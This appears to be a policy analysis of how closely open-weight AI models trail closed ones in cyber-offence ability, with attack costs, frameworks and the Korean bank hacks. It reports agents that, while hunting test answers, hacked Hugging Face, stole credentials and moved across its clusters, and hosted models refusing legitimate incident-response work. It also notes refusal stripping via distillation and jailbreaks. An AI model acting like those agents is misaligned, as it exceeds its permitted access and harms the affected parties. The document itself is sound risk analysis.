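|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Leading releases | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the best | General | About 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the best | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
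| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4 |

The main evidence for the common claim that the gap is closing is that UK AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly over a similar period, and in December UK AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July. Open models have been improving quickly, but since the summer they have probably improved no faster than closed ones.

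The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI in July shows the practical effect of a few months' lag. The testers asked models to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in Chrome, in tasks like those in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and recorded how far each model got. A model might first make the program crash, then learn to read and change its memory, and finally achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached this last step, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

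The testers also tried the models on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing whole attacks) with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times.

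GLM-5.3 followed in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it trailed the leading models.

By December, an open model had matched the closed model that was the most capable in June. UK AISI built new cyber ranges with better security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close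 but failed (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

With so few attempts, these differences could easily be chance, so the result supports no claim stronger than "about as good". In July, UK AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but this result shows that one now has. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, but OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so by early December.

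### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because testers measured different abilities. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on one of CAISI's maths tests, but 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on a cyber test. Biology matters a great deal for misuse, but few public measurements of the lag there exist. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind on both biology and cyber, according to The Next Web. UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

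Public benchmarks tend to understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers may tune their models towards public tests, and questions from those tests can end up in the training data by accident.

DeepSeek's own results placed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results and included private ones, found V4 Pro closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In maths and science, V4 Pro scored within six percentage points of GPT-5.5. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

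Testers also count the months in different ways. Suppose closed models reach a score of 50 in January and 60 in March, and no open model reaches either score until one gets 60 in November. That model is eight months behind, but open models took ten months to reach 50. *How far behind are open models?* counts both gaps, because it assigns every gap that an open model closes to that model's release date. One of its data points therefore lists Kimi K2.5 as ten months behind, although the model itself was closer.

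The lag also grows between open releases. An open model released in August that matches a closed model from March is five months behind on its first day and seven months behind in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Epoch's cyber estimate compares "today's" best open model with closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Epoch counted back from October, its figure for GLM-5.3 is compatible with UK AISI's shorter lags, because UK AISI counts back from the open model's release.

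Results also vary with elicitation, the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as writing better instructions or giving it better tools. UK AISI did no special elicitation for the open models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined attacker would do that work, and good software around a model can make up for some lack of ability. In June the security firm Aisle claimed that its system of AI agents was already outperforming Mythos on several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

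In most of these cyber comparisons, testers switched off the American models' filters, which members of the public can't do. The comparisons therefore understate how useful open models are in practice relative to closed ones. For attackers who can't get past Anthropic's filters, the most capable model they can use for an attack may already be an open one, even though an unfiltered Claude model would be better.

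### Token limits and the cost of an attack

Every test stops an agent after a set number of tokens, and a higher limit gives it more time to try again. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. It reports that the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when testers gave it up to 10 million tokens for tasks it had failed. But more tokens don't always change how open models compare with closed ones. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks, and when it tried 50 million on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

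Token limits also don't account for differences in price, although an attacker's budget is in money. In UK AISI's July study, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than even Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model. Kimi K3 does sometimes succeed. If its true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, seven attempts give it a slightly better than even chance of completing the attack at least once. A real company might notice the failed attempts, but a criminal could also spread them across seven companies.

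Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per success on Doing Life, where the model succeeded three times in ten. The Firefox exploits that GLM-5.3 built cost about $1,000 each in computing. These are small sums for a criminal group, but they exclude the cost of first getting into the network, because the ranges provide that access.

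An attacker who wants to avoid renting hardware or using a hosting service needs a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. These models trail the frontier by more than larger open models do. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they match a given level of frontier performance within a year.

A cyber range is also easier to attack than a defended network. The Last Ones has a deliberate path for the attacker and no staff watching for intruders, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The newer ranges have better defences but still no human defenders. UK AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many real attacks would succeed. These simplifications matter less for estimating the lag between open and closed models, because both faced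 the same network.

### How open developers catch up

Recent Chinese gains have come largely from post-training, in which a developer trains a model further on particular tasks after it has learned from huge amounts of text. Z.ai writes in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly reports that the company started with Kimi K3 and used much more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The tasks covered hundreds of kinds of work.

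Post-training can make an existing model more capable within months, without the expense of building a new base model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced GLM-5.3 in August, and it reports that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled from one version to the next.

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's improvement in hacking "emergent" and writes that it came faster than expected. But according to Axios, the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of the gain may have surprised it.

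Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's cyber ranges. Perhaps Moonshot removed too little, or perhaps breaking into a network depends mostly on skill at coding and long tasks, which no developer wants to remove. If the second explanation is right, open models will get better at hacking even when their developers try to prevent it.

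Catching up is also easier than leading because the leader has already shown what is possible. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long cyber tasks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved some that summer.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials attribute Chinese progress to copying through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of requests, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

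Distillation also affects safety, because whoever copies a model chooses which of its answers to train on. Someone who collects only useful answers will transfer the original model's skill without its refusals, and has no access to the filters around it.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign actors of unauthorised distillation campaigns. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes its argument that the resulting models don't match the original's full performance but seem comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost". That summer, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American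 export controls cover.

The Decoder's report suggests that the test results fit the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that work. The report includes no account logs or other direct evidence for the accusation, and no response from Moonshot.

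This guess is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Open models often do well on public benchmarks and poorly elsewhere, and a developer can produce that pattern by concentrating on well-known tests. Exploit development is also among the hardest cyber tasks, so a weaker model would do badly at it wherever its training data came from.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed Kimi K3 by three months and equalled Mythos 5 on network attacks, despite using the same base model as K3 and less hacking data. Moonshot would have struggled to copy that skill directly from Anthropic's public service, which is filtered, but copied answers might have helped indirectly by improving the model's general coding.

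Moonshot's and Z.ai's accounts of their training don't establish whether they used American models' outputs. Both companies credit post-training, the stage where a developer would most naturally use another model's outputs. The best evidence would probably be in the American companies' records, which might show large groups of linked accounts sending systematic requests. Even good evidence of copying would not show how much it contributed to a model's ability.

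Lebovic doesn't dispute that Chinese companies distil, but he argues that distilled models are no longer always inferior, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. This weakens one reassuring conclusion from the White House's argument, that copies will always be noticeably worse than the originals.

### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

If distillation accounts for much of the progress, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting copying and limiting who can use their best models. Mythos Preview was available only to selected users, which gave outsiders few outputs to copy. If reinforcement learning accounts for more of the progress, the supply of chips matters more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Pukar Hamal,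 who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model.

Despite this sevenfold difference in computing power, the lag has been only months. Scarce chips may slow Chinese developers less than the ratio suggests, because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already run. A shortage could slow them more if progress comes to depend on ever larger amounts of reinforcement learning, as Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests it might.

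Chinese companies could lengthen the lag faster than any American policy could, by withholding their weights. Z.ai briefly did so with GLM-5.3, delaying its release by two weeks and giving selected security partners access first. A six-month delay would roughly double the time defenders have, without making China's developers any less capable. An American or European developer could also shorten the lag by publishing a model close to the frontier, since defenders face the same problem whichever country the weights come from.

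Faster progress at the frontier would widen the gap in ability between the best closed and open models. But attackers could still get each new level of ability after about the same number of months, and each level would be a larger step than the last.

According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will match the most capable closed models of late 2026. The lag measured so far supports this, since four to seven months after December 2026 is April to July 2027. The forecast would be wrong only if the lag grew to more than a year, longer than any of these testers' estimates since the start of 2025.

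## Why one country's weak safeguards affect everyone's risk

Someone who wants AI help with a crime needs only one model that can do the task and doesn't refuse. If Claude and GPT both refuse, they can download GLM or Kimi. This is the substitution argument, which implies that protection against a particular kind of attack depends on the most permissive model capable of helping with it, wherever its developer is based. If an attacker can use a permissive Chinese model, strict American models do little to protect a hospital in Ohio or one in Chengdu.

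Developers face the same problem when they decide which models to publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar model with minimal evaluation. The first company's restraint then delays public access to such a model only until the second company catches up.

### Weakest-link public goods

Economists call something a public good when people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Traditional theory took the total amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared that rule with two others:

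- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount everyone gets and each x is one person's contribution. The weakest-link rule applies to a chain in which each person makes one link. The best-shot rule applies when one success is enough for everyone, such as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, even though a single lazy member can ruin the result for everyone. The shortfall is worst under best shot. Under summation, a person can contribute little and rely on the others. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody else can make up for one person's shortfall, so that person suffers from it and has a reason to fix it. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot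 Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the theory.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and warns that some of Google's precautions would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

However, Hirshleifer's fairly optimistic conclusion doesn't apply to AI companies. It assumes that whoever makes a weak link also depends on the chain, but a company that publishes a permissive model gains users and prestige while nearly all the harm falls on strangers. Governments are closer to Hirshleifer's chain-makers, because their own hospitals and banks are exposed to the models their companies publish. This is some reason to expect more from agreements between states than from companies' goodwill, unless a government believes attackers will mostly strike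 its rivals.

The analogy also needs an adjustment for ability. A feeble model that answers every question does nothing to weaken protection against a task it can't do, so the minimum covers only some of the models:

protection against a task = min(safeguards of each model able to do that task)

For the hardest tasks, the list may contain only two or three closed models, and their developers then control the risk completely. The list grows as other developers catch up.

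A published model, unlike a weak link in a chain, can't be replaced. If Z.ai trains its next model to refuse more, people can still use GLM-5.3. For any given task, a new release can therefore lower the minimum level of safeguards but not raise it. The target's defences can still improve, but Hirshleifer's theory is discouraging about how much people will do. Repairing a flaw in a web browser is close to a best-shot good, since one company's repair protects everyone who installs it, and Hirshleifer expected people to do least to provide goods of that kind.

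### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and doesn't estimate real risk. It uses compliance rates from CAISI's 2025 tests of jailbroken models, 8 percent for strict models and 94 percent for permissive ones. The other inputs are assumptions: strict models can do every harmful task, permissive models can do half of them, and an attacker uses a strict model only for tasks that permissive models can't do.

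The share of tasks on which this attacker gets help is:

(0.5 × 94%) + (0.5 × 8%) = 47% + 4% = 51%

Suppose the strict developers cut their compliance rate from 8 percent to 1 percent. The attacker still gets 47 percent from the permissive models and 0.5 percent from the strict ones, for a total of 47.5 percent, which is only 3.5 percentage points lower than before. If the permissive developers instead cut their rate to 8 percent, the total falls to 8 percent.

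In this example, a one-point cut in either group's compliance rate has the same effect, because each group handles half the tasks. The permissive models matter more because their rate has 86 points to fall before it reaches 8 percent, whereas the strict models have only 8 points left to lose. The result also depends heavily on how many tasks the permissive models can do:

| Share of harmful tasks that permissive models can do | Attacker gets help now | Strict models cut to 1% | Permissive models cut to 8% |
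|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6% | 10.3% | 8% |
| 50% | 51% | 47.5% | 8% |
| 90% | 85.4% | 84.7% | 8% |

Making closed models stricter reduces risk nearly three quarters as much as fixing permissive models when the permissive ones are weak. But once permissive models can do nine tasks in ten, making other models even stricter does almost nothing to reduce the risk from attackers who switch to the permissive ones. A shorter capability lag brings the world closer to this second case, which is lower in the table.

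The example probably understates what strict developers achieve, because it treats all tasks as equally harmful. The tasks that only the best models can do may be the most dangerous, and on those tasks the cut from 8 to 1 percent removes seven eighths of the help.

Many attackers also don't switch to a more permissive model. Some use the chatbot they already have and give up when it refuses, and a developer may ban or report others before they think of looking elsewhere. If half of all attackers never leave the strict models, the average rate of help falls from 51 to 29.5 percent. Cutting the strict models' rate to 1 percent then lowers the average by 5.25 percentage points instead of 3.5.

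But attackers can ask more than one model. If ten models each answered 8 percent of requests and their refusals were independent, an attacker who tried all ten would get help 57 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because refusals aren't independent: a request that alarms one developer usually alarms the others. Still, the 8 percent in the table's last column understates a patient attacker's chance of getting help.

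The largest omission is open weights. Training a permissive model to refuse 92 percent of requests helps only against people who use it as released. Someone who removes the refusals gets help with every task the model can do, which brings the total to 54 percent, slightly worse than the original 51. Attackers don't need the skill to remove the refusals themselves, because Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models without their safeguards, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Hundreds of these are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which the company had delayed for extra safety testing. The fall from 51 to 8 percent is therefore an upper limit on what better refusal training could achieve, and the real gain for open models would be much smaller.

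### How much harm a model adds

These percentages measure how often models give answers, not how often attacks result. Critics of the substitution argument say the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A would-be attacker can already use search engines, textbooks and ready-made hacking software. Even with perfect instructions, the attacker may lack the necessary skill or materials, and the target may be well defended.

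The objection is strongest where the obstacles are physical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks, notes that building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise and fissile material, which no chatbot can supply. For biological weapons, one obstacle is that companies that make DNA can screen their orders. If such barriers hold, a model that answers nearly every question might cause hardly any additional deaths.

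Marginal risk is also easier to assess than absolute risk because it compares a model with something familiar. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. The brief lists several possible baselines for comparison, including what humans can do, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

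How much risk a new model appears to add can depend on the baseline. GLM-5.3 might add little compared with the previous month's best open model, but a great deal compared with the world of 2023. If every developer compares its model with the latest public one, each release can be judged acceptable because it adds only a little risk, even as the total grows.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 followed this kind of reasoning. The company fine-tuned a version to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, and released the original. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts as new models are released and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

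A fixed baseline avoids the problem because small increases from one model to the next add up when measured against it. For chemical and biological threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for judging whether a model can replace scarce weapons experts.

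Those who think marginal risk is growing reply that agents increasingly replace skill. A novice who receives an exploit from a chatbot still has to know what to do with it, whereas an agent can run the exploit, read the error message and try again. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an example. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI's models, looking for the answers to their hacking test, used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several of its internal computer clusters over a weekend. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks.

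The break-in used closed models running with reduced safeguards, so it shows what an agent can do but not what an attacker could have done with an open model at the time. But by December, the open Kimi K3.1 Pro was completing whole attacks on simulated networks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concludes that such tools lower the cost of broad, prolonged campaigns with many stages.

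The reply to the marginal-risk objection is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. An agent can do nearly all the work of a cyberattack on a computer, but someone still has to grow a pathogen in a laboratory. OpenAI's highest risk tier for biological and chemical weapons includes a model that uses laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without a person, so the company evidently doesn't expect the physical barrier to last forever. Defences matter too, and Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intruders. The objection is therefore weakening fastest in cybersecurity, which is also where permissive open models are best measured.

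### Pressure on strict developers

The substitution argument gives strict developers a reason to relax their safeguards. If a rival's model will answer anyway, a refusal may lose a customer without preventing much harm. There is little evidence of how much business developers lose through refusals. Companies that leave American models for Chinese ones mostly mention price, as Lindy did. Security firms are the most likely exception, because their ordinary work looks like an attack.

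A clearer sign of the pressure is in the safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out what they will do about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause, dating from April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with a dangerous level of ability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The framework allows this only if:

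- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but its conditions are fairly demanding. A less prominent passage may matter more. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this routine judgement publicly.

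The April 2026 version of Google's framework treats competitors as one factor in deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this reasoning, or to stay stricter than the other developer.

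According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the risk depends on all frontier developers. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current policy, from July 2026, Anthropic warns that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

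Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It has also made promises that depend on competitors being careful. If it has strong evidence that all the other developers of highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models if necessary. This resembles the behaviour Hirshleifer expected in a chain, where people have good reason to strengthen their own link if the others are strong. But one careless competitor is enough to prevent Anthropic's condition from being met.

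There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause, which is fairly good evidence that it hasn't, since the clause requires a public acknowledgement. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework, and required stronger safeguards for it, although capable open models with weak safeguards were already public. The clause may change. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

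Outsiders can't tell whether Google has relied on its own reasoning about competitors, because Google wouldn't announce it. No company is known to have lowered a specific safeguard in response to a specific Chinese model. The closest known cases are Anthropic's policy change, made in anticipation of careless rivals, and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, for which OpenAI compared the danger with that of existing models.

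Loosening safeguards would also do more harm than the clauses might suggest. If the strict models' compliance rate in the worked example rose from 8 to 50 percent, still far below the permissive models' 94, attackers who switch between models would get help with 72 percent of tasks instead of 51. The whole increase comes from tasks that the permissive models can't do. A strict developer can therefore loosen its safeguards without adding much risk only on tasks that rivals' models already perform well.

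OpenAI's clause refers to a whole "capability area", which is a broad category. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra are both dangerous in cybersecurity, but only Astra broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network, so weak safeguards on Kimi would be a poor reason to weaken Astra's. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this if the company applies it to individual tasks.

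### What strictness costs defenders

Hugging Face found another drawback of strict models while investigating the July break-in. The intruding agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened, find out which credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The hosted models they tried first blocked these requests because the providers' safeguards, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

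The company's disclosure doesn't name those models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. The intruders' data, including stolen credentials, never left its systems.

According to Hugging Face, its monitoring system, which also uses a language model, raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2 did the forensic analysis. Some press accounts gave GLM-5.2 more credit. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that Hugging Face used the Chinese model to detect the attack. The episode still became a standard argument for open models. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, used it to argue that closed models are not inherently safer. Wei, a former correspondent for Chinese state television, also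 pointed out that Washington had spent months describing Chinese open models as a security threat.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. According to The Next Web, he argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. He concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

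Neither gave a count of attacks prevented or enabled, and one investigation can't settle which effect is larger. But Papadatos's point about speed is persuasive when applied to organisations that lack Hugging Face's staff. A hospital with two IT technicians gains little from a model it has no time to install, while a criminal needs to set up the same model only once.

Another reply is that closed developers can serve defenders by checking who they are. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users to be exempted from some of its filters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage, and calls for putting advanced AI into their hands. Identity is a better basis for granting access than the wording of a request, because an attacker and an investigator may submit exactly the same code.

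Such schemes would have helped Hugging Face only if it had been approved beforehand, since a company doesn't want to apply for access during a break-in. They also don't solve the confidentiality problem, because the investigators would still have had to send live credentials to another company. A bank or a defence ministry may find that unacceptable even if the developer approves its account quickly.

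Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code, which requires less permissiveness than helping anyone who announces a crime. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 mostly refused to help when the request announced a crime, but it didn't refuse exploit work when the request stated no purpose. An attacker could therefore benefit from the same leniency by not mentioning their purpose.

Defenders, like attackers, can switch to another model when one model's restrictions block their work. Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 because not every capable model had the same restrictions. If all developers adopted the strictest current rules, attackers would have fewer alternatives, but so would a company that needed to analyze malicious code in its logs and had no approved account.

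## Misuse on record in cyberattacks, terrorism and biology

If the substitution argument is right, attackers will use whichever capable model doesn't refuse them. Real attacks are the best test of this, but investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. They did after a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, because the attacker left working files open to the internet.

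### The South Korean bank attacks

Smalley's *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026) describes the attacks as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The first breach came to light on 30 September, and by 6 October, she reports, the attacks had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions.

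Two firms accounted for most of that total. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

The official count rose as more firms checked their systems:

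| Date of count | Firms | Data exposed | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | At least 7 | At least 68,000 people | Breaches in which officials suspected AI agents |
| 14 October | 16 | About 100,000 records | Suspected AI-agent attacks |
| 5 November | 37 | More than 470,000 records | Data leaks reported since 30 September |

*AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) attributes the October figure of 16 firms to the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator. That figure is the better estimate of the AI campaign because the November count, in *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026), covers 40 data leaks without separating those that involved AI. By then thieves had also taken about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online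 financial businesses, though not from their customers.

The regulator's two statements conflict on what leaked. In October it listed names and resident registration numbers (South Korea's national identity numbers), but in November it said the leaked data included neither.

Officials linked the attacks to ARTEX, a program that automates penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had published it earlier that year on GitHub, a website for sharing code. ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). Its GitHub page carried a warning not to run it against real online systems.

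On 8 October the engineer withdrew ARTEX, citing misuse, and the GitHub page disappeared, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already downloaded the program could keep using it, as can people who have downloaded a model's weights.

### Several countries' models in one campaign

The American security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The servers held ARTEX settings and records of AI sessions. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American company xAI's Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for AI agents that write and run code.

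Press reports often said the attacker used Claude, but Claude Code can send requests to other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that some sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, and that it is unclear which model ran the others. When the attacker asked "Claude" where people sell stolen Korean data, another company's model may have answered.

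The attacker combined a Chinese tool, two Chinese models, an American model and another American company's software. The attacker could still have used Grok if Chinese models had been blocked, or DeepSeek and GLM if American safeguards had been stricter. FAR.AI had found Grok's predecessor easy to jailbreak, so the version the attacker used may also have been fairly permissive.

This fits the substitution argument, but it doesn't establish that the attacker switched models because of refusals. People also combine models because one is cheaper, another is better at code, or an account has reached its usage limit.

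It is also unclear how much open weights mattered. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, a business that sells access to other companies' models. If the reseller passed requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have filtered them, although it might have seen only the reseller's account. If the reseller ran its own copy of the weights, DeepSeek would have had no control over the requests. Either way, the attacker was apparently renting a model from someone who could have monitored or refused the requests.

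### What investigators have not established

The attacker's identity is unconfirmed. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying the attacker is "likely a Chinese speaker and financially motivated". The firm has moderate confidence in this assessment, which it bases on the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool, and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are stronger evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX.

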